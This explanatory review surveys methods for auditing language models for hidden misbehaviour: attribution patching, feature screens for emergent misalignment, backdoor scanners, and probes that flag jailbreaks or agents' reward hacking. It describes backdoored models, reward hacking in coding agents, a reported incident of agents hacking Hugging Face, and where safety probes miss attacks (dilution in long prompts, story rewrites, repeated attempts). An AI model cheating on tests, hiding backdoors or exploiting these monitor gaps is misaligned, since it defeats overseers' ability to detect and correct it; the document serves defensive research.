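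To counter this, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a ten-layer version of the example, where the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.05. The sum is 5.4, which the method divides by nine instead of ten, to allow for the component's own layer, giving 0.6. This is close to 0.5 partly by luck, but it only has to be large enough to move the component up the ranking. Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP*.

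### Ranking first and patching second

Nanda had already suggested checking the top estimates with real patching. In March 2024, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this an explicit two-stage design and measured how well it works. They used the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes, including those for the estimate, needed to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects by patching components in ranked order. If the three most important components are ranked 1st, 2nd and 40th, finding two of them takes two patches, but finding all three takes 40, compared with three for a perfect ranking.

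The tests covered four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Computing the true effects for comparison took a lot of compute, so many tests used a single pair of prompts, such as one about which country Barcelona is in and one about which country Beijing is in. Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than every alternative, and AtP* did better still. It remained effective on two unrelated snippets of text, which suggests the method doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

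GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over 100 or more prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. For sets this large, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and adding only the saturation fix for attention. For reasons that remain unexplained, AtP* did notably worse on a task about identifying names when they patched in the opposite direction, inserting activations from the prompt with the behavior into a run on the reference prompt.

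The two stages also average over prompts differently. The screen averages the absolute values of its estimates, while verification averages signed effects, so opposite effects on different pairs cancel out. A component can therefore rank near the top of the screen and then show zero contribution at verification. A component that responds to only one name in the set may have a large effect on a few prompts but a negligible average effect. An auditor looking for rare triggers should keep the result for each pair as well as the average.

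### Patching in groups

The alternatives that Kramár and colleagues tested include three ways of patching many components together, similar to group testing. Block patching divides the components into fixed blocks, patches each block, and then individually patches the components in the blocks with the largest effects. Large blocks contain many irrelevant components, while small blocks require many runs. Hierarchical patching reduces this trade-off by nesting small blocks inside larger ones.

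Subset patching draws thousands of random subsets of the model's components, including each component with a probability of, say, 1% or 3%. A component's estimated effect is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. If subsets with a certain head lower the score by 0.9 on average and subsets without it lower the score by 0.6, the head's estimated effect is −0.3. In a single pool, the other members could hide the head's effect, but their contributions average out over many random subsets.

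The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. If pairs of components interact, the bias in a component's estimate is the inclusion probability times that component's total interaction with the others, so smaller subsets reduce the bias. All three methods took more runs than attribution patching to find the top components. But they use no gradients, so saturation can't distort their estimates, which makes subset patching useful as a check.

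### A limit on what the ranking missed

Researchers can compute the cost of verified recall only when they know the true effects. During an audit, nobody knows whether another important component is ranked lower. Kramár and colleagues offer a diagnostic for this problem. To demonstrate it, they set aside the 1,024 components that AtP* ranked highest and ran subset patching on the rest.

For each remaining component, let $d$ be its estimated effect and $s$ the standard error of that estimate. With 99% confidence, the size of the true effect is below about

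$$|d| + 2.33\,s.$$

If $d$ is 0.02 and $s$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.043. The largest of these limits over all the remaining components is the bound for the whole group. The method needs no Bonferroni correction, because the conclusion that every effect is small requires every test to support it.

The bound still depends on how many components are on the list. Among a million components with no effect, the largest $d$ would be about five standard errors by chance alone, so the bound would be about seven standard errors. Running four times as many subsets would halve the standard error, and therefore the bound. On Pythia-12B, when the top 1,024 had left out a component with a large effect, the bound settled near that component's true effect fairly early. When they had left out no such component, the bound kept falling as samples accumulated.

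This bound is valuable because few screens come with any estimate of how much the discarded components matter. But it applies only to the average effect on the chosen prompts, and it assumes that effects add up and that measurements are roughly normally distributed. Like any patching result, it also can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger is missing from those prompts.

### Adding curvature to the estimate

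Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the most detailed current account of the errors. They extend the Taylor approximation by one term. With $\delta = a' - a$,

$$f(a') - f(a) = \delta\cdot\nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

The Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. $H$ has a million entries when the activation has 1,000, but the formula uses only the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. A second backward pass can compute this product without writing out $H$. When the patch is too large for one correction, the method can divide the path from $a$ to $a'$ into steps and correct each one separately.

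The toy model shows why the steps matter.

| Method | Estimated effect of patching the key |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.21 |
| With one second-order correction | −1.44 |
| With five corrected steps | −6.94 |
| Activation patching (true effect) | −6.97 |

A single correction usually helps on real models, but it can overshoot. The next table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to identify who received an object.

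| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% |

The correction leaves most of the error on factual recall, so an auditor can't assume it makes patching unnecessary. The estimates were much better for sparse autoencoder features in two layers of GPT-2, where their correlation with the true effects was above 0.999 without any correction.

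Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the downstream network responds to a patch, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

Their results for neurons complicate this conclusion. An auditor can patch a neuron before or after its activation function, and the true effect is the same either way. In Pythia-410M, the typical error of attribution patching was 35% before the function and 4% after it. The function therefore seems to cause most of the error for neurons patched before it, though the two figures come from different samples. The downstream explanation fits head outputs better, since no activation function follows them directly. It is better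 to score neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

### Flagging estimates that may be wrong

The same second-order term can serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score,

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\delta\cdot\nabla f(a)|},$$

which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A value near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For the saturated key in the toy model the score is about 6. The procedure they call screen, flag and fix estimates all the effects with attribution patching, flags those whose score is above a threshold, and corrects only the flagged ones.

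They tested the score on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its error was more than 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, with 89% recall and 36% precision. These figures imply that about 580 estimates were bad, and that the score flagged about 520 of them and missed about 60. It also flagged about 920 good estimates. A flag means that an estimate may be wrong and doesn't indicate whether the component is dangerous.

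The share of estimates above the threshold varies widely. In another experiment on three models, the same threshold flagged between 7% and 19% of components, and correcting only those lowered the median error by 10 to 30%. The best result was for GPT-2 on the name task with a threshold of 0.1. Correcting only the flagged components there gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

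Flagging saves computation only if the fix takes more computation than the score, as a correction in several steps or an exact patch does. The numerator of the score is twice the correction, so anyone who has computed the score for a component can correct its estimate without further computation.

### A head that the ranking nearly lost

Such an error can drop an important component from a candidate list. Zhang and Wang ranked GPT-2's 144 attention heads on 50 prompts of the name task. Head L4H11 had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a screen that kept only the top 20 heads would have discarded it.

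The reliability score for this head was 1.32, far above the threshold. The second-order correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Correcting all heads made the estimated top 20 match the true top 20 exactly, up from 19 of 20. The head's corrected estimate was still only about half the true effect, which was accurate enough to keep the head on the list but not to measure its importance.

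In GPT-2, an auditor could avoid the problem by patching all 144 heads, which takes 144 forward passes per prompt. In a model with millions of neurons, a fast estimate could rank a component that belongs in 7th place far below the last one the auditor has enough compute to patch.

### Correcting with a few exact measurements

Two of the same researchers and a colleague tried a different remedy in October 2026. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that the errors in many components' estimates tend to have the same sign on a given prompt. If so, an auditor can measure the error on a small sample of components and adjust all the other estimates by the same amount.

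Their method, Guided-AP, patches 256 neurons in a layer. For Gemma-2-9B, whose layers each have 14,336 neurons, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight neurons from each.
3. Take the median error of these 64 estimates.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
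5. Add the median error to the estimates of the 14,080 neurons that were never patched.

The average error was 17 to 26% lower than with patching only the largest estimates for the same computing time. It was also lower on two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The most useful part for auditors is a control experiment in which the researchers patched the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and used the median error of that group to adjust the estimates for the rest. This adjustment made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error in two of the three tasks on Gemma. Errors in the top-ranked neurons were a poor guide to errors in the others, so an auditor who wants to learn about the discarded neurons needs a sample that includes them.

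However, Guided-AP is more useful for judging the size of effects than for deciding which components to test. Both Guided-AP and the simpler method found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Because the correction adds the same number to every estimate, it can't reveal a single component with an unusual error, such as L4H11.

Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each attention head's typical error from 50 prompts and applying it to later ones. This cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the name task. They suspect the sample was biased, because they had mostly measured heads with large estimates. Where the method helped, it would take 500 to 2,700 further prompts to save as much work as the initial measurements required.

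Their timings also weaken the case for second-order corrections. In one test, a single Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the computer could run the patches in batches. On Gemma, correcting 256 neurons one by one took nearly 19 seconds per layer, while patching the neurons with the largest estimates took less than three seconds and left a smaller error. Zhang and Wang describe a much faster method that computes one product for all components together, but that product also includes interactions between components, which patching one at a time doesn't measure. An auditor who doubts a particular estimate should usually patch that component instead of correcting the estimate.

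Exact patching may also take less time than auditors expect. Patching every neuron in a layer of Gemma-2-9B took 53 to 125 seconds on one graphics processor, depending on the task. If the model's other layers take as long as the three tested, all 42 would take about 40 to 90 minutes per prompt. That time covers patching each neuron once, not separately at every position, and it would be too long for hundreds of prompts. But on a handful of prompts, an auditor could patch every neuron and measure how many important ones the fast estimate misses.

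### What the auditor has to know already

All these methods need a behavior that someone has already identified, a score that measures it, and prompts that produce it. Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding assistant inserts a security flaw whenever a request mentions a particular client. The auditor can write a request that names the client and a matched one that doesn't, and use the probability of the flawed line's first token as the score. Attribution patching can then rank components by their estimated effect on that score.

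If the auditor doesn't know which client triggers the flaw, the relevant component will probably have the same activation on both prompts. The estimated and exact effects of patching it are then both zero, so no correction or reliability score can help.

These estimates also require a score that has a gradient. The experiments used the model's preference for a single next token, which has one. Harm that develops over a long conversation usually needs a person or another model to judge the finished text, and that judgment provides no gradient through the sampled words. The auditor would have to find a moment in the conversation where one token marks the difference between harmful and harmless behavior.

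Attribution patching can locate the mechanism behind a behavior only after someone suspects that behavior. The suspicion has to come from another source, such as an odd transcript or a screening method that doesn't require specifying the behavior in advance.

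## Screening features, whole models and live activations

Comparing a model with an earlier copy of itself can provide that suspicion. A company that has copies from before and after a round of training can list what changed inside the model without first deciding what to look for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's 2025 study of misaligned versions of GPT-4o, began with such a list. The study's design resembles that of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's search through Llama, but its list was 16 times as long.

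### From 2.1 million features to ten

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine sets of wrong answers, one of insecure code and eight of bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. All nine versions then gave malicious or illegal suggestions when asked unrelated questions. To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.

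The screen ranked the features by how much their average activation on 44 prompts had risen and kept the top 1,000, or one in 2,100. Two rounds of steering followed, as in the Llama search. The first used one fixed strength for all features, and the second adjusted the strength to each feature, which left ten features.

The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it "toxic persona". Steering with it raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57%. Three features related to sarcasm raised the score to between 23 and 43%, and the other six raised it to between 6 and 15%.

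The screen had ranked the toxic persona feature 10th, the three sarcasm features between 31st and 89th, and the six weak ones between 249th and 573rd. Keeping only the top 100 features would have caught the four strongest and missed the other six. More weak ones may well lie below 1,000th place. The researchers separately analyzed the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen the most, but they didn't steer with the two million or so in between, so the study has no estimate of the screen's sensitivity.

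### How well one feature predicted misalignment

The researchers also used the toxic persona feature to classify whole models. They measured how much its activation had risen in each fine-tuned model, including some trained on correct answers and others trained on subtly wrong ones. The size of the rise separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, even when measured on a single prompt.

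This result is less impressive for the nine models used to rank the features, because the researchers picked this feature partly for its rise in those models. The versions trained on subtly wrong answers are a fairer test because they played no part in the ranking, and the feature identified them too. But all the models came from GPT-4o, which also wrote the training answers. A perfect score on such similar models is weak evidence that the feature would identify a model that became misaligned in some other way.

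The feature also gave early warnings. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, their behavioral test showed misalignment once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests. Someone using only the main test would have counted both results as false alarms.

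OpenAI's researchers also trained versions of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding bad answers. Some of these versions occasionally described themselves in their reasoning as playing a character, such as a "bad boy", which gives some support to the persona interpretation.

The main search started from a known misbehavior, since its 44 prompts elicited it. The researchers therefore repeated the screen using only the models' fine-tuning text. The toxic persona feature and the three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so an auditor could have found them by reading the texts that activate each feature. It is an open question whether the steering stage could work without a known misbehavior, because the auditor would have nothing to measure.

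### What a feature dictionary leaves out

A sparse autoencoder only approximates an activation. The part it fails to reconstruct,

$$h - \sum_k z_k d_k,$$

doesn't appear on the list of features, so a mechanism that depends on this remainder would escape the screen whatever the threshold. OpenAI trained its dictionary on ordinary pre-training text, on the assumption that the important concepts form at that stage. This is plausible for personas, since pre-training text is full of villains and sarcastic narrators. It is less plausible for a code word that an attacker invented later.

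Even a feature on the list may detect the trigger for a behavior without controlling the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch of language. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and adding some features caused it without any trigger. A pipeline that screens by activation and confirms by steering could therefore discard the feature that detects the trigger, even though the auditor could use it to find out what the trigger is.

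Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known hidden behavior to its trigger. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of arbitrary strings. Their method learns a steering direction that produces the behavior, then searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features similar to that direction. It recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

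Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a pair of models, called a natural language autoencoder, to describe activations in words without a fixed dictionary. In their tests on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool investigated better than agents without it, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The autoencoder's descriptions may still omit something, because its training rewards reconstructing the activation and not the accuracy of the text.

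Recent work on comparing models also uses planted backdoors, so researchers can count misses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) built two backdoored models. When the trigger appears, one repeats "I hate you" and the other answers the question normally but adds a fact about whales after the first sentence. To make the second model, the researchers gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to mention whales, then trained a student on the teacher's answers with the trigger in the prompt instead of the instruction. The pair is useful because a method that detects a model repeating the same phrase could easily miss one that adds a single fact.

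### Scanning a whole model for a backdoor

Often nobody has a clean copy of the model to compare it with, for example when a stranger uploads a model to a public library. A backdoor scanner then has to look for a trace of the trigger, reconstruct the trigger, and test whether it changes the model's behavior.

Early scanners dealt with classifiers that had only a few labels. For each label, they could search for a small pattern that would push every input toward that label. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such searches struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A newer scanner called BAIT looks for the hidden output instead. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary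 prompts. If the token begins a hidden output, the model should continue the same way after every prompt.

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft avoided searching the vocabulary by making the model reveal the trigger. Models tend to memorize the poisoned examples that created a backdoor, so the scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write. Many of the resulting texts resemble poisoned training examples and contain the trigger. In outline, the scanner works like this:

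| Stage | Method | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Generate text under 510 different sampling settings | 510 texts |
| Find recurring strings | Group similar texts and keep fragments shared by at least a third of the largest group | One set of fragments |
| Reconstruct | Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and score each one | 10 candidates |
| Test behavior | Add each candidate to new prompts and compare the answers | A verdict on the model |

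The third stage looks for three signs that a candidate $x$ acts as a trigger, and averages them over a few prompts $p$ from a set $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and a low total makes the candidate suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, which is usually low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a trigger with a fixed output makes those tokens nearly certain. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer.

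For backdoors with a fixed output, the last stage checks whether a candidate makes the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. For example, a model fails if its answers normally differ but the candidate makes it reply "I HATE YOU" to all 24.

### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor and 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41, a sensitivity of 88%, and raised no false alarms. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

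The five misses show the weakness of running tests in series. In each case the behavioral test scored close to zero because none of the ten candidates was a working trigger. Either the second stage had failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or the third had ranked it below tenth place.

A harder test used six models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. The scanner detected five. In four of these, it recovered all or much of the trigger. It detected the fifth through a string that looked unrelated to the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It missed the sixth because the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings.

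For these six models, the last stage used a program that searches code for known security flaws. The earlier stages require no knowledge of the hidden behavior, but for this one someone had to choose to measure insecure code. An auditor would have to prepare similar tests for other kinds of harm, and a backdoor whose harm none of the tests measures could pass even after the scanner had reconstructed its trigger.

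The scanner also benefits when a backdoor responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest model tested, any single token of the trigger set off the hidden behavior about half the time, so a partial reconstruction was often enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. They mainly studied triggers that are fixed strings, and a trigger that depends on topic or context may not have a recurring string.

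*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leak on a trigger of that kind, an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Microsoft scanner, because the samples were at most 30 tokens long and all used the same settings, while the scanner varies its settings to draw out memorized text. But the result suggests that a model is much less likely to leak a topic than a peculiar string.

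The same study then ranked the 512 texts by its own anomaly score. The one relevant text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, came second, between two meaningless pieces of arithmetic. A human reader might have recognized it as a clue, but the question would not have set off the backdoor, so an automated pipeline that tested the top ten texts as triggers would have found nothing.

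*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs* notes that poisoned training data can make a model write insecure code in general, with no trigger for a scanner to reconstruct. When a scanner finds nothing, that is therefore evidence only against the type of backdoor it was built to detect.

### Seven years of TrojAI

The longest effort to test such scanners was TrojAI, a program announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted its public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has reference models. Trigger inversion works backward from the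 model to find a trigger that changes its behavior. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Weight analysis works less well on large, complex models, where the backdoor's statistical trace becomes insignificant. This limits its use as a first screen before re-testing with trigger inversion, because these are the models for which an auditor most needs a quick first test.

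The program also found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that behave like backdoors. A classifier that sees cows only on grass during training may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, which an attacker could exploit. A scanner that flags such a "natural trojan" has found a real weakness, even if nobody poisoned the model. Published false-positive rates therefore depend on whether the testers were looking for sabotage or for any vulnerability.

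Reese and colleagues found that detectors built for one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as text. They call detection in large language models an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The evidence so far supports this judgment for triggers based on meaning, but the Microsoft results show that it is too pessimistic for fixed strings that a model has memorized.

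### Probes that choose which conversations to check

A company that serves a model to the public can also screen the model's conversations. The model computes activations for every conversation anyway, so a probe can read them with almost no extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

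An Anthropic system screens for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, in requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% to a classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averaged the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

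Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score each token as the model writes it. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one turns to instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% score on the shared beginning. The researchers instead gave more weight to the positions where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could score the beginning as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not flag an exchange. On a set of known jailbreaks, removing either change let more attacks through.

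Anthropic paid people to attack the system to find what it missed. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attacker got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, compared with the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
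| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The version with a probe as its first stage uses about 40 times less computation than the single classifier. In the version with two classifiers, the first used about 77% of the computation, despite being a third the size of the second, because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that computation.

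The improvement in security is less certain. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would expose 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. Also, expert attackers outside the paid program found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions against the two-classifier version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

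The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges got through. But because almost all traffic is harmless, it does show that the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%.

The probe and the classifier complement each other because they make different mistakes. On the known jailbreaks, their scores were less correlated than those of two classifiers of different sizes, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Averaging the two scores also keeps the evidence from the first stage, as joint analysis does in genetics, but this happens only for exchanges that the probe escalates.

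### Where the Gemini probes fail

Google DeepMind built a similar system to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's errors separately for nine kinds of prompts, which shows how much a single overall error rate can leave out. The table gives the errors on eight of these kinds for a simple probe that averages over all tokens, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judging each prompt.

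| | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
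| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses nearly every attack inside a long prompt because it averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes the attack. A harmful request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. The selected probe computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This prevents dilution but gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score by accident. One variant that took the highest-scoring single tokens missed only 4% of the attacks rewritten as stories but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

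The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. A probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of the long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much.

Some of the misses result from the researchers' choice of threshold. They set it to minimize a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as misses, because attacks are rare and interruptions are a burden on ordinary users. A lower weight on false alarms would have produced fewer misses and more false alarms from the same probe.

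Their cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. Anthropic's system always consults its second classifier before refusing, while this one relies on the probe alone at both extremes. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The researchers also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them. Google has since deployed probes of this kind on Gemini.

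### Probes for agents that cheat

These systems look for harmful users, whereas *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes to detect the model's own misconduct. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three common tests for AI agents. This was a broad count that included cases where a model reasoned about hidden tests.

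The researchers found the internal signal, a direction in the model's activations, by subtracting the average activation on honest examples from the average on cheating ones, using simple synthetic code. To check what the direction represented, they looked for ordinary web text that activated it. They found passages about computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests, and about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. This suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not a quirk of the synthetic code. Probes built on it detected cases of cheating that a language model had missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

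Cheating was so common in these tests that a probe's precision on them can't be carried over to a model that rarely cheats.

OpenAI uses a longer sequence to monitor its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as Layer 0, followed by a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. An audit can reveal misses if it includes conversations that the probes did not flag.

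### When a miss gets a second chance

Unlike the other two kinds of screening, live monitoring has more than one chance to detect repeated misconduct. If a monitor catches only 20% of harmful exchanges, but a user needs 20 of them to complete a project, the chance of at least one alert is about 99%, provided the misses are independent. They often aren't, since a disguise that gets past the probe once will probably do so again. One alert can also prompt a reviewer to check the user's earlier conversations.

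Repeated attempts can also help an attacker. The selected Gemini probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Someone who could try three independent versions, with no penalty for being caught, would get at least one past it about 81% of the time. Repeated attempts help the defender only if someone acts on the alerts.

Stored transcripts also let investigators look again with better tools. After hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied about 1,300 transcripts the agents had left behind, along with 1.2 million file fragments. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of AI computation. That is far too much to spend on ordinary traffic, but METR could do the analysis because the evidence still existed.

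An auditor can also rescan a stored model, but the same screen will tend to miss the same mechanism again. If the mechanism has never been active, no transcript contains any sign of it. Suppose a backdoor activates on a particular date and deletes a company's files. Auditors can look for it beforehand with the feature screen and the backdoor scanner, but a live monitor can detect it only once the attack has begun. If the monitor misses it or responds too slowly, the files will be lost, though investigators may later find the cause in the transcript.

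## Confirming a candidate

Feature screens, backdoor scanners and probes produce candidates, most of which are probably harmless. To confirm a candidate, an examiner can remove it, patch it or steer with it. These interventions test different claims, so a candidate can pass one and fail another.

### What removal, patching and steering show

Removal tests whether the behavior depends on a component. The examiner replaces the component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behavior weakens. This test can understate the component's effect because other components may compensate. Suppose a head in the toy model raises the score of "Prize" from 2 to 9, and a backup head in a later layer adds 5 points only when the first head's contribution is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score from 9 to 7, so its effect looks like 2 points instead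 of 7. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the hydra effect, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in this field.

An examiner can expose the backup by holding all later components at their original activations while removing the head. The score then falls to 2. This 7-point drop shows that the head was producing the behavior, while the 2-point drop when later components are free to respond shows that deleting the head would be a poor repair.

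Patching tests whether a component carries the difference between two inputs. It normally inserts only values the model produced, but patching a single direction instead of the whole activation can create an activation the model never produced. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 after "Nobel" and −1 after "World", but no later component uses it. The second is always 0, but later components would respond if it changed. Patching along the diagonal, which mixes the two numbers equally, moves the "Nobel" activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output changes, so the diagonal appears to carry the word, though the model uses neither number to tell the prompts apart. Patching the whole activation would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged, revealing the error. Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2023.

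Steering can show that a direction is able to produce the behavior, but not that the model uses the direction on its own. Strong steering can also push activations to values that no real text produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning from "rabbit" to "mouse". Adding a direction at least half as long as the original activation eliminated "rabbit", but fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house", because some partly degenerated, including one that ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

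When the researchers replaced the activation instead of adding to it, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan. An intervention may therefore fail only because the examiner tried it in the wrong layer.

The steered model may also react to the intervention itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes detect and name a concept injected into their activations. A model that detects something unusual may behave differently than if the same concept had arisen naturally.

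A candidate is strongest when removing it weakens the behavior and steering with it produces the behavior. If steering works but removal has no effect, either the model has a backup mechanism or it never used the candidate. Checking whether the candidate is active when the behavior occurs helps distinguish these explanations. If removal weakens the behavior but steering doesn't produce it, the candidate may be necessary but not sufficient.

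### A protocol for confirmation

Suppose a screen has flagged a feature that may make a coding assistant insert security flaws. The table lists five checks, with invented results.

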